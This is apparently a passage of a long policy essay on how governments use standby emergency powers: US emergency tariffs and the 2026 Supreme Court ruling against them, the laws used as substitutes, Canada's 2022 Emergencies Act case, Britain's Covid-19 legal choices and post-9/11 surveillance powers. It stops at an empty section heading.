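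By 2019 presidents had cited the economic emergency law in all but a few of their national emergencies. The Brennan Center argues that a power used this regularly is a tool of standard policy, and that ordinary law should govern it.

Presidents have also declared emergencies more often in recent years. They declared 62 national emergencies up to September 2019, or about 1.5 a year. President Biden declared 11 in four years, or nearly three a year, and Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term. These totals include all types of national emergency, but most of the older ones involved sanctions.

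The totals do not measure how many sanctions the law caused. Goitein notes that Congress has largely accepted the law's routine use. Without the law, Congress would probably have passed some of the sanctions as ordinary legislation, more slowly and perhaps with narrower terms, while others might have failed.

For nearly half a century, no president used the 1977 Act to impose tariffs. In early 2025, Trump declared that illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China had created a public health crisis, and put a 25 per cent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10 per cent on most Chinese ones. In April he declared a second emergency over trade deficits, which he said had hollowed out American manufacturing. He imposed a tariff of at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries.

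The law also let him change the rates at will. Less than a week after setting the April tariff on Chinese goods, he raised it from 34 to 84 per cent, and the next day to 125 per cent. With the earlier tariff, the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent.

### Did Congress mean to allow this?

The government conceded in court that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. It relied on two words in the 1977 Act, which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. It argued that a tariff is a common way to regulate imports.

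Kavanaugh's dissent gives the best evidence for that reading. In August 1971 President Nixon announced a 10 per cent surcharge on almost all imports. When importers sued, the government defended it under the Trading with the Enemy Act, and in 1975 an appeals court agreed that the Act's word "regulate" covered the surcharge. Two years later Congress used the same wording in the new Act, and a House committee report on the bill mentioned Nixon's surcharge and the court's decision. Kavanaugh asked why Congress would have repeated that wording if it had wanted to exclude tariffs.

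Six justices rejected the government's reading in February 2026. They found no other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax, and noted that Congress explicitly mentions tariffs or duties when it lets a president impose them. The economic emergency law also lets the president "regulate" exports, which the Constitution bars Congress from taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

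The majority thought one limited decision from a specialised court was too little to show what Congress meant in 1977. Chief Justice Roberts added that Nixon's surcharge had lasted less than five months, and that Nixon had first cited two trade laws and relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act only when importers sued. Kavanaugh's view is that Nixon didn't cite the Act at first because he did not want to suggest that America's allies were enemies. On Roberts's account, the 1971 surcharge was an early case of substitution, in which the government used a law about trading with enemies in place of trade laws that might not have been enough.

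Kavanaugh does show that some members of Congress knew a court had read these words to cover tariffs. It is harder to believe that they meant to allow tariffs of any size for any length of time. In 1974, between Nixon's surcharge and the new Act, Congress had passed section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows temporary tariffs but caps their rate and duration. A president who could impose unlimited tariffs by declaring an emergency would have little reason to use section 122.

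The government also argued that courts should read emergency laws generously because Congress cannot foresee every crisis, an argument that matters for any standby power. The Biden administration had said much the same when it tried to cancel student debt. Roberts rejected the argument both times, though only two other justices joined that part of his tariff opinion. He wrote that a president who claims a power of such economic importance needs clear permission from Congress, even in an emergency. Kavanaugh replied that the Court had never applied this rule to foreign affairs, where Congress often deliberately gives presidents wide discretion. He quoted Jackson's warning in his steel seizure opinion against forcing Congress to set narrow standards in that field.

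Congress probably intended to delegate broadly in 1977, since the law uses nine verbs to describe what the president may do and doesn't specify which kinds of threat qualify. But Congress could have intended a broad power without intending it to include taxation.

The ruling limited what a president can do after declaring an economic emergency, but it did not restrict when a president can declare one. The government had argued that courts cannot review the declaration, and the Court struck down the tariffs without settling that question. Trump could still declare an emergency over trade deficits and impose some other restriction that the Act clearly allows.

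### What the government did after losing

Kavanaugh wrote that the majority had concluded, in essence, that Trump "checked the wrong statutory box". He predicted that the ruling might make little practical difference because other laws allowed the president to impose most of the same tariffs, though some required extra steps.

The ruling was a direct test of substitution, because the Court removed one power while the president's aims stayed the same. Soon after the decision on 20 February, Trump proclaimed a 10 per cent tariff under section 122 on imports from all countries, with some exceptions. White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026) reports that the new tariff began on 24 February, at the same minute that customs officers stopped collecting the old ones.

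No president had used section 122 for tariffs before, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). The law applies to "fundamental international payments problems" and allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent for 150 days, after which only Congress can extend them. The administration said trade deficits were such a problem.

A trade court disagreed on 7 May, by two votes to one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Court Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs* explains that the majority found the president had identified a trade deficit and several related deficits, but none was a "balance-of-payments" deficit as Congress understood the term in 1974. The court declined to block the tariff for everyone. In June an appeals court let the government keep collecting it while the case continued, finding that the government was likely to win.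 The tariff therefore ran for its full 150 days.

The section 122 tariff expired on 24 July, just as new tariffs took effect under section 301 of the same Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026). The government must investigate a country's trade practices before it can impose tariffs under section 301. The section 122 tariff had kept import taxes in place for five months before the new tariffs began.

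In the same month Trump turned to an even older law, section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which allows tariffs on countries that discriminate against American businesses. The National Law Review's *First-Ever Section 338 Tariffs* (2026) describes 50 per cent duties on nearly $20 billion of Canadian goods, to begin in August. The administration cited Canada's treatment of American cars, alcohol and dairy products.

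The table compares the four laws.

| Law | Grounds for a tariff | Main limits | Use by this administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic emergency law (1977) | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | None on tariffs, on the government's reading | 2025 to February 2026 |
| Section 122 (1974) | Serious international payments problem | 15%, 150 days | February to July 2026 |
| Section 301 (1974) | Unfair foreign trade practices | Investigation, consultation and published findings | New duties from July 2026 |
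| Section 338 (1930) | Discrimination against US businesses | 50%, no automatic expiry | Canadian goods from August 2026 |

Section 338 had gone unused for 96 years when Trump used it to impose tariffs on Canada. Its history is a warning against assuming that an unused power will stay unused. ABC News' *Untested in court, Trump's new tariffs on Canada raise legal questions* (2026) reports that officials considered using it against Spain in 1932 and Communist China in 1949, but never did. American policy after the Depression favoured negotiation, and until Trump's second term few trade lawyers knew that the law was still in force. Nothing in the law itself had prevented its use; earlier presidents had preferred other methods.

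The legal scholars Peter Harrell and Jennifer Hillman, whom ABC News cites, doubt that the tariffs on Canada are lawful. They argue that section 338 allows only tariffs that offset the harm from discrimination, and that the administration never calculated that harm. The administration also taxed unrelated goods, such as hockey sticks and cement. Other lawyers think that the trade laws of 1962 and 1974 replaced section 338. Mann (2026) reports in *Section 338 Tariffs on Canada Explained* that a court challenge was under way by October.

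Kavanaugh's prediction was largely right about whether there would be tariffs, but less so about what kind. Under section 122, the government could not have charged 145 per cent on Chinese goods, raised rates overnight without a ceiling, or kept the tariff beyond 150 days without a vote. The ruling also exposed the government to billions of dollars in refunds. In the invented example of 100 crises, the 2025 tariffs look mostly like an intervention that would have happened without the emergency power, but on a smaller scale and under tighter limits.

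The order in which the administration used these laws also suggests that strict limits on one power do little to restrain a government that can use a looser one. Section 122 was available from the start, but the administration began with the law that it read as having the fewest limits.

This test cannot show what a government does without any standby power, because each replacement was another law that Congress had passed in advance. The president was also unusually committed to tariffs, and a less determined government might have stopped after losing in court.

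### The border wall, energy and the Alien Enemies Act

Trump defended the wall emergency in public mainly on grounds of speed, saying he could have built the wall over a longer period but would "rather do it much faster". Goitein considers it the first national emergency under the 1976 Act that a president declared expressly to get around Congress in a policy dispute.

A better legal defence is that Congress had already delegated the power. It had chosen not to define an emergency in the National Emergencies Act, and it had passed a separate law that lets the Pentagon redirect construction money during one. Its refusal to fund the wall in 2019 did not repeal either law. This is a reasonable reading of the statutes, but it lets the president treat any lost vote on spending as an emergency. Congress probably did not want that in 1976, when it was trying to bring emergency powers under control.

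Trump declared another border emergency in January 2025. Goitein writes that he relied on the declaration to transfer hundreds of miles of federal land to the Defense Department weeks after he announced that the "invasion" at the border was over. The emergency powers remained available after their declared cause had, by his own account, passed.

On the same day in January, he declared a national energy emergency. The order described "insufficient energy production" as an unusual and extraordinary threat. In January 2026 he extended the emergency for another year. Agencies have used it to keep coal plants from retiring, to shorten environmental reviews of energy and mining projects, and to challenge state environmental laws.

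Critics dispute that there was an energy shortage. Goitein points to the country's large exports of oil and natural gas, and Diamond to the administration's efforts to stop wind power. Those efforts contributed in 2025 to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity, enough for almost 10 million homes. Wind farms can't generate power on demand, which might justify keeping coal plants open, but it gives a government worried about a shortage no obvious reason to block wind power.

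War with Iran later disrupted world energy markets. Trump had made the original declaration more than a year earlier and for other reasons, so it was still premature. But the disruption shows how hard a premature declaration can be to reverse, because once a real crisis arrives, the government can cite it as a reason to keep powers it took before there was one.

Courts may have little basis for reviewing one use of the energy emergency. Trump relied on the emergency to waive limits in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct investment in domestic industry. The waiver requires only that a national emergency exist. Diamond explains that courts often treat the declaration itself as a political question they should not decide, and that the waiver removes the other standards they could use to judge what agencies do.

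The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 has a more specific trigger. It applies only in a declared war, or during an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government. When Trump invoked it in March 2025 against alleged members of the gang Tren de Aragua, he therefore had to connect the gang to a foreign state. His administration claimed that the gang had invaded the United States at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela. It used the Act to deport 137 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador.

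Goitein finds that much of the evidence contradicted the claim about Maduro's government, and reports that most of the men had no criminal record. The 1798 trigger did not prevent the deportations, but it forced the government to make a factual claim that others could check. In Oregon, Trump called up the National Guard under a law that similarly requires that he be unable to enforce federal law with regular forces. A judge he had appointed blocked the deployment, calling his determination "simply untethered to facts".

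## Canada and Britain: strict emergency laws that were rarely used

Unlike the US National Emergencies Act, the current emergency laws of Canada and Britain define an emergency, set conditions that a government must meet before acting, and require an early vote in parliament. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 went unused for almost 34 years. No British government used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 in its first two decades, even during Covid-19. Strict drafting may explain why the laws were so rarely used, but there are other explanations, and comparing these laws with the older ones they replaced helps to test them.

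### Canada's old law and its replacement

Canada's Parliament passed the War Measures Act in August 1914. Governments used it in both world wars and again in October 1970, after separatists in Quebec kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. During the Second World War the government used it to remove Japanese Canadians from the west coast and intern many of them. In 1970 the police arrested nearly 500 people, most of whom were never charged.

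Cabinet alone decided when to use the law. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) sets out the old condition for using it, which was "war, invasion or insurrection, real or apprehended". The Act defined none of those words, and it made Cabinet's proclamation "conclusive evidence" that the condition had been met, which left courts almost nothing to review.

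Parliament replaced the law in 1988 to prevent similar abuses. The original bill would have let Cabinet declare an emergency whenever it was "of the opinion" that one existed. Legislators instead required a belief "on reasonable grounds", which a court can check against the evidence, and added a last-resort test in committee.

The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) has separate rules for natural disasters and epidemics, public disorder, international crises and war. A government that wants to declare a public order emergency has to follow these rules:

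1. The situation must be urgent, critical and temporary. It must either seriously endanger Canadians on a scale that a province cannot handle, or seriously threaten the country's sovereignty, security or territory.
2. It must arise from a threat to Canada's security, such as espionage, sabotage or "serious violence" for a political, religious or ideological purpose.
3. No other Canadian law can deal with it effectively. This is the last-resort test.
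4. Cabinet must consult the affected provinces, normally in advance. If only one province is affected, that province must first say that it cannot cope.
5. Ministers must ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration within seven sitting days. Either house can end the emergency by voting no.
6. The emergency expires after 30 days unless Cabinet renews it, and each renewal goes to Parliament too. The limit is 90 days for disasters and epidemics.
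7. Within 60 days of the end, the government must set up an inquiry into why it declared the emergency and what it did. The report must reach Parliament within 360 days.

The declaration takes effect at once, so Parliament votes on an emergency that has already begun. But a simple majority in either house can end it, and the government has no veto like the US president's.

### The 2022 convoy

On 28 January 2022 protesters in hundreds of vehicles reached Ottawa to oppose pandemic restrictions, including a new vaccination rule for truckers who crossed the border. They blocked the streets around Parliament with trucks and said they would stay until governments lifted every Covid-19 mandate. Others blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge at Windsor, the country's busiest crossing. Ottawa's police chief said on 2 February that there might not be "a policing solution". The city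 declared a local emergency on 6 February, and Ontario declared a provincial one on 11 February.

By the time the federal government acted, the police had made progress at the border. They cleared the Ambassador Bridge on 13 February, two days after a court ordered the blockade to end. On 14 February the federal police, the RCMP, arrested 11 people at Coutts, Alberta, and seized a cache of weapons, including 14 firearms. Prosecutors charged four of those arrested with conspiracy to murder. About 500 vehicles remained in downtown Ottawa.

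Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency the same day and issued two sets of measures on 15 February. The first banned public assemblies likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting trade or movement, interfering with critical infrastructure or supporting serious violence. It also banned most travel to such assemblies and any funding for them, and it let officials require towing companies to remove trucks. The second ordered banks, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to freeze the accounts of anyone directly or indirectly involved and to report those holdings to the police or the intelligence service.

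The RCMP gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and organisations, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts. A witness told Parliament on 25 February that there were about 260 accounts, holding $7.8 million (transcript, openparliament.ca, 2022). The Finance Department's figure of about 280 "financial products", worth some $8 million, includes credit cards and lines of credit as well as bank accounts (openparliament.ca). The RCMP said in its *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) that its list covered "influencers" in the Ottawa protest and the owners or drivers of vehicles who refused to leave, and that it never gave banks a list of donors.

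Between 17 and 21 February the police arrested 196 people in Ottawa and removed 115 vehicles. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February. The government revoked it two days later, before the Senate had voted.

The emergency lasted nine days, much shorter than most American ones. The coming Senate vote and the certainty of an inquiry may have encouraged ministers to end it early, but the police had also cleared the streets by then. The 30-day limit cannot explain the difference, because it was still three weeks away.

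### The inquiry and the courts disagree

Justice Paul Rouleau led the compulsory inquiry, which reviewed more than 85,000 documents and interviewed 139 people. The Public Order Emergency Commission's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the 2022 Public Order Emergency* (2023) concluded that the government had met the Act's threshold. Rouleau reached that conclusion "with reluctance", according to CTV News' *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, commission finds*. He thought that better handling of the protests could probably have made the emergency unnecessary, and he accepted that reasonable people could reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

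In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed. He held that there had been no national emergency, because the evidence did not show that other laws were inadequate. He acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight and might have supported the declaration if he had been in Cabinet at the time.

Three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. They found that Cabinet lacked reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat of serious violence. The weapons at Coutts were the one clear example of such a threat, and the police had already dealt with them. The government also argued that the economic damage from the blockades amounted to serious violence against property. The judges rejected this argument, partly because it would let a government treat a peaceful blockade of a pipeline or railway as a security threat.

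The head of Canada's intelligence service had also advised cabinet that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a security threat. The country's most senior civil servant requested another assessment on 14 February, but the government declared the emergency before anyone had written it. In her memo to the prime minister, she argued that the protests did fit the definition, but added that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

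On the last-resort test, the Federal Court of Appeal pointed out that the police could already arrest people for blocking highways, intimidation or defying a court order. Hours before the declaration, the head of the RCMP had written that the police had "not yet exhausted all available tools". She did not get to present this view to the ministers' meeting on 13 February. The judges thought Ottawa's police lacked officers rather than legal powers, and the emergency measures supplied none. Most provinces had also told the federal government that the declaration was unnecessary.

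The government's best argument is that the Act's test is whether existing laws would be *effective*, and police in Ottawa had failed to enforce those laws for more than two weeks. The protest lost momentum after banks began to freeze accounts. The judges agreed that the measures were useful, but said that suspending the normal division of power between Canada and its provinces requires "more than convenience". They also faulted ministers for never explaining in their written reasons why criminal law, the army or police from elsewhere would not have been enough. Better records might have helped the government in court on that point, but would not have supplied the missing evidence of violence.

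The judges also found two breaches of constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026), an official summary of the ruling, explains that the ban on assemblies criminalized protesters who had not breached the peace themselves, and that the financial order allowed unreasonable searches because it made banks hand over information without a warrant.

Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) welcomes the ruling and calls the protests a local problem that Ottawa mishandled and Ontario was slow to address. Its author had assisted lawyers for one of the challengers. He also notes that courts in Britain, Canada and similar legal systems have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies, which makes the ruling unusual.

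The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026). The court's public file on the case lists filing deadlines up to May 2027 but no hearing date (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026). The government argues that the lower courts' approach "neuters the Act" and will hamper responses to future crises (CP24, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026).

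If the rulings stand, the only use of the Emergencies Act was premature, since the trigger had not been met and ordinary law would have been enough. The Act's strict conditions did not stop a government that knew its legal case was open to challenge, but they did let others prove afterwards that it had acted too soon. The inquiry revealed the RCMP email and the intelligence service's advice, and the challengers used both in court over the government's objections. Under the War Measures Act, Cabinet's proclamation would have settled the matter. But the appeal ruling came almost four years after the banks had unfrozen the accounts, so it can only influence later governments.

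### Britain's old law was already strict

Britain passed its Emergency Powers Act in 1920, when the government feared a joint strike by miners, railway workers and transport workers. The Act let the government declare a state of emergency when someone threatened to cut off food, water, fuel, light or transport for a large part of the population. Governments declared 12, all because of strikes. The emergency declared for the General Strike of 1926 continued for months after the nine-day strike ended, because the miners remained on strike. Edward Heath's government declared five between 1970 and 1973.

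The 2004 Act covers many more dangers, including terrorism, disease and serious harm to the environment. Emergency regulations under Part 2 can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can. But ministers must show that the need is urgent, the measures are proportionate, and existing law might not be effective enough or would take too long to use.

| Law | Trigger | Role of parliament | Time limit | Uses |
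|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Measures Act (Canada, 1914) | War, invasion or insurrection, real or feared | No confirming vote | None | 3 in 74 years |
| Emergencies Act (Canada, 1988) | Defined national emergency that no other law can handle | Either house can end it | 30 days for public disorder | 1 in 38 years |
| Emergency Powers Act (Britain, 1920) | Threat to essential supplies or transport | Both houses must approve regulations within 7 days | One month, renewable | 12 in 84 years |
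| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 (Britain, 2004) | Serious threat to welfare, environment or security; existing law inadequate | Both houses must approve regulations within 7 days | 30 days, renewable | None in the first 20 years |

The law Canada replaced had almost no checks, but Britain's old law already had a one-month limit and a seven-day deadline for approval by both houses. British governments still declared 12 states of emergency under it. A government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can expect to win the approval vote, so it may have little reason not to declare an emergency.

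### Which law Britain used for Covid-19

The pandemic seemed to be the kind of event Parliament had in mind in 2004, since the Act's definition of an emergency includes a threat of serious illness or loss of life, but ministers used two other laws. They imposed the lockdown in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had expanded in 2008, after the SARS epidemic, to let ministers restrict gatherings and movement to control an infection. They also put a new law, the Coronavirus Act 2020, through Parliament in under a week.

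Civil servants had drafted much of the Coronavirus Act years earlier, as a bill for an influenza pandemic. A draft bill like this is an alternative to a standby power, because officials can do the slow work in advance but the government gets the power only if Parliament votes for it. In this case Parliament voted so quickly that members had little time to examine the text.

The new Act let retired doctors and nurses return to work, moved court hearings online and gave ministers power to close schools. It was set to expire after two years, and the House of Commons could vote every six months to end its temporary powers. However, England's lockdown did not depend on the Act, so those votes did not decide whether people could leave their homes.

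In urgent cases, the 1984 Act lets ministers bring regulations into force before Parliament approves them. The regulations lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both houses approve them. The first lockdown became law on 26 March 2020, the day after Parliament rose for Easter. The Commons approved it on 4 May, 39 days later. Under the 2004 Act, ministers would have had to recall Parliament within days, win approval from both houses within a week, and issue the rules again after 30 days.

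The Hansard Society, a British charity that studies Parliament, counted more than 500 sets of pandemic regulations by early 2022. Many dealt with minor matters such as deadlines and benefits. Most of the rules that restricted daily life in England took effect before either house had voted on them. After its own backbenchers revolted in September 2020, the government promised to hold votes on major national measures before they took effect, where possible. It did so for the second lockdown in November, but the third took effect in January 2021 several hours before the vote.

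Jacob Rees-Mogg, who managed government business in the Commons, told members in March 2020 that ministers had known about the virus too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the 2004 Act. This reading is weak because the Act covers emergencies that are about to happen and does not require surprise. A stronger argument against using the 2004 Act is that ministers could not show existing law was inadequate, since the 1984 Act already allowed a lockdown and there was time to legislate for the rest.

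Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, thought that the 1984 Act did not allow ministers to confine healthy people, and that they preferred it to the 2004 Act because it exposed them to less scrutiny. The Court of Appeal held in December 2020 that the 1984 Act did authorise the lockdown. That ruling also supports the ministers' choice of law, because a broad reading of the 1984 Act makes it harder to argue that they needed the 2004 Act.

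Sumption may still have been right about the motive. Monthly renewal would have meant about two dozen rounds of votes over two years, and a government with a rebellious party had reason to avoid them. But ministers usually use a law written for the specific problem before a general one, even when they are not trying to avoid scrutiny. The evidence does not show which motive applied, and the effect on Parliament was the same either way.

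### Why the laws went unused

Canada's long gap without using emergency powers, from July 1988 to February 2022, is little evidence about whether the stricter law restrained anyone, because it could easily be chance. Canada had used such powers three times in the previous 74 years, or about once every 25 years. If uses had continued at random at that average rate, the chance of none during the gap would have been about 26 per cent. Two of the three uses were for world wars. If only the other use, in the 1970 crisis, is counted, the chance rises to about 64 per cent.

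The Canadian Constitution Foundation, one of the groups that challenged the 2022 declaration, told the inquiry that Canada had come through terrorist attacks, economic hardship and a pandemic in those years without using the Act. But none of these was a world war, and governments had other laws for most of them.

British governments declared 12 emergencies in the first 54 years of the 1920 Act and none in its last 30. Chance is a poor explanation for this gap. At the earlier rate, the probability of going 30 years without a declaration would be about 1 in 800. That figure exaggerates the contrast because the declarations came in clusters, but something had clearly changed. The stricter Act cannot explain the change, because Parliament passed it three decades after the gap began.

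Strikes did become less common. Britain lost about 29 million working days to them in 1979 and fewer than a million in most years after 1990. But governments also chose not to declare emergencies over serious disputes. James Callaghan's Cabinet considered a declaration during the strikes of early 1979 and decided against it. Margaret Thatcher's government got through the year-long miners' strike of 1984–85 with coal stockpiles and ordinary policing. Heath had lost an election during his last state of emergency, which may have made his successors reluctant to use the power.

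British ministers also used narrower laws before 2004. When protesters blocked fuel depots in September 2000, the government obtained powers under the Energy Act 1976 instead of declaring an emergency under the 1920 Act. The strict conditions introduced in 2004 cannot have caused that choice. Legislatures keep passing laws for particular problems, such as fuel shortages, terrorism and disease, and each one reduces the need for a general emergency law.

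A last-resort test strengthens this tendency. It bars a government from using the general law whenever a narrower one would work, however weak the narrower law's checks are. In Britain in 2020 the narrower law, the 1984 Act, had weaker checks, much like the law behind the American tariffs of 2025. A looser Civil Contingencies Act might not have changed the ministers' choice, because the 1984 Act would still have let them wait weeks for a vote. Parliament would have had to tighten the 1984 Act to get an earlier vote.

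Canada provides some direct evidence that conditions on emergency powers can deter a government from using them. In April 2020 Trudeau's government consulted the provinces, as the Act requires, about using it against Covid-19. The premiers opposed the idea, and the government did not declare an emergency. The provinces imposed lockdowns under their own laws, while the federal government restricted travel under its quarantine law. In February 2022 most provinces again objected, but Cabinet declared an emergency anyway. The duty to consult was the same both times, but in 2020 the provinces were already responding to the emergency themselves, while in 2022 protesters' trucks were parked outside Parliament.

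## Surveillance: powers enacted after 11 September 2001

Most surveillance powers don't depend on a declared emergency. Officials can use one whenever a case meets its legal test, usually with a judge's approval, so they may use a single power thousands of times a year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress created many such powers, beginning with the USA PATRIOT Act that October. The government interpreted section 215 of that Act broadly to collect nearly all phone records from some companies, but it apparently never used the "lone wolf" provision of 2004. Police use delayed-notice search warrants mainly in drug cases. Intelligence agencies still collect data under section 702, a 2008 law, although Congress let it expire in June 2026.

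### Section 215 and the phone records

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a court that meets in secret to approve spying inside the United States. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) describes how section 215 changed the rules for business records. Before 2001, the FBI could ask the court for records from only four kinds of business: transport carriers, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental firms. It also needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 let the FBI demand "any tangible thing" from anyone if it was relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying.

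In 2006 the FISA court accepted the government's argument that this wording allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government reasoned that a phone company's whole set of records was relevant because some would concern terrorists, analysts could not tell in advance which ones, and they could find the connections only by searching the whole set.

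This argument has no obvious limit, since it would make everyone's bank and travel records relevant too. But the judges heard only the government's side, and they renewed the order about every 90 days. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, concluded in 2014 that section 215 did not authorise the programme. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015.

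However, President Bush had ordered the bulk collection in October 2001 on his claimed constitutional authority. The government moved it under section 215 only in 2006, after newspapers had exposed parts of his wider surveillance programme. The collection would therefore have begun even if Congress had never passed section 215. In the invented example of 100 crises, it counts as one of the 15 interventions that happen without the power.

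Section 215 may still have kept the programme going. Without it, the government would have had to ask Congress for a new power in 2006 or continue under a legal theory that was already controversial. The statute also made the programme easier to challenge once it became public, because judges could compare the programme with the statute's text.

Congress banned bulk collection in June 2015 and created a narrower programme. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for a particular phone number or similar identifier with a suspected link to terrorism. The order covered the number's contacts and their contacts. If every number had 100 contacts, one order could reach about 10,000 numbers.

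A witness from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Congress that the NSA had collected more than 151 million call and text records in 2016 and more than 534 million in 2017. The witness called this the opposite of what the reform was meant to achieve. But both years came after the reform, so the increase does not show that the NSA collected more than under the bulk programme.

The new programme produced very little. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) put its cost at more than $100 million over three years. The board found that the programme gave the FBI new information only twice, leading to one investigation, and that the data contained repeated errors.

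In May 2018 the NSA began deleting every record it had received under the programme, because some of the data from phone companies was faulty, and it later stopped collecting records. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, Wiegmann, Orlando and Morgan (2019) gave the Senate the views of the Justice Department, the FBI and the NSA. They presented the decision to stop as proof that the government had used the power responsibly, and asked Congress to keep the law in case the NSA needed it again. The decision shows that an agency will sometimes stop using a power voluntarily, but the NSA gave up little, because this power was expensive and nearly useless.

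The officials had a better case for the rest of section 215, which the FBI used to get hotel, car rental and driver's licence records. Prosecutors can get similar records with a grand jury subpoena, but some spying investigations involve no crime, and others rely on classified evidence that a grand jury can't see. The government used this part of section 215 to get records fewer than 76 times a year on average between 2015 and 2018.

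Congress postponed section 215's expiry from December 2019 to 15 March 2020 but did not renew it by then, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. The pre-2001 rules returned for new investigations, but the government can still use section 215 for investigations that began, or offences committed, before the deadline. ODNI reports six business records orders in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025, and has identified none under the stricter pre-2001 rules.

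The FBI can also use national security letters to demand phone, credit or bank records without a judge's approval. It issued about 8,900 to 11,200 letters a year from 2023 to 2025. These totals show that the FBI had an easier way to get many of the records it wanted, but they are not evidence on their own that the letters replaced section 215 orders, because agents used them long before section 215 lapsed.

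### The lone wolf provision

To wiretap someone under FISA, the government normally has to show that the person is working for a foreign power, which can include a terrorist group. In August 2001 FBI agents detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a French flight student who later pleaded guilty to conspiring with the September hijackers. They did not ask the FISA court for permission to search his laptop, because they thought they couldn't link him to a foreign group. Congress tried to close this gap in 2004 with the lone wolf provision, which covers people who engage in international terrorism on their own, unless they are American citizens or permanent residents.

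There is no public evidence that the government ever used the lone wolf provision. *We Didn't Need Lone Wolf Provision to Catch Lone Wolf*, a post by emptywheel on a national security blog, quotes an official's 2011 testimony that the provision was still unused. Wiegmann and colleagues said the same in November 2019, four months before it expired. Congress had renewed it several times in the meantime.

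The agencies argued that groups such as ISIS inspire attackers they do not direct, and that a terrorist may break with a group and act alone. They also said their failure to use the provision showed that they would use it only when necessary.

A simpler explanation is that the provision rarely helped. The government had to show probable cause that a foreigner was engaged in terrorism or preparing for it. Investigators who know that much can often get an ordinary criminal warrant, or have already found a link to a terrorist group. In 2011 the FBI arrested Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi citizen in Texas who had bought ingredients for a bomb and had no known ties to a terrorist organisation. He seemed to be the kind of suspect Congress had in mind, but the FBI caught him without using the provision. The provision's lack of use is therefore weak evidence of government restraint.

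### Delayed-notice search warrants

Police who search a building normally announce themselves and leave a copy of the warrant. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act lets a judge authorise officers to enter secretly, look around and take photographs, and tell the owner up to 30 days later. Judges can extend the delay. The government argues that immediate notice might lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or might endanger a witness. The judge must find such a risk before approving the delay.

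Delayed-notice warrants became common within two decades. Senator Russ Feingold pointed out in 2009 that only three of the 763 requests in the 2008 fiscal year concerned terrorism. By the 2020 fiscal year, courts were issuing close to 20,000 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021). Drug cases accounted for more than 70 per cent of these warrants, and terrorism investigations for fewer than 250, or a little over 1 per cent at most.

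The shares were similar in 2011. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts found that 82 per cent of that year's requests, including requests for extensions, involved drug offences. The Guardian's *The majority of ‘Sneak & Peak’ searches were for drug-related offenses* (2021) reported that less than 1 per cent of searches involved terrorism.

These figures show mission creep on a very large scale if the purpose of section 213 was to fight terrorism, but its text covers any federal crime, and secret searches in drug cases are older than the Act. The Congressional Research Service describes two earlier appeals court cases, both about suspected methamphetamine labs, in which judges gave different legal reasons for requiring police to notify the owner. Section 213 gave police a clear rule for all such cases. When Feingold raised his figures, David Kris of the Justice Department replied that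 the power was meant for criminal cases, so its use against drugs did not surprise him.

Kris was right about the law. Congress passed a general police power as part of its response to a terrorist attack, and police used it for general policing rather than gradually stretching a counterterrorism power. As early as October 2003, the Justice Department had acknowledged using the warrants in nonviolent cases unrelated to terrorism, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing*.

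The increase in delayed-notice warrants since 2008 also overstates the growth in secret entries into homes, because investigators have used these warrants to find fugitives with devices that imitate mobile phone masts and to identify computers remotely. Some of the increase probably reflects the spread of phones and new tracking methods, which would have created demand for such warrants under any clear rule.

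### Section 702 and searches for Americans' data

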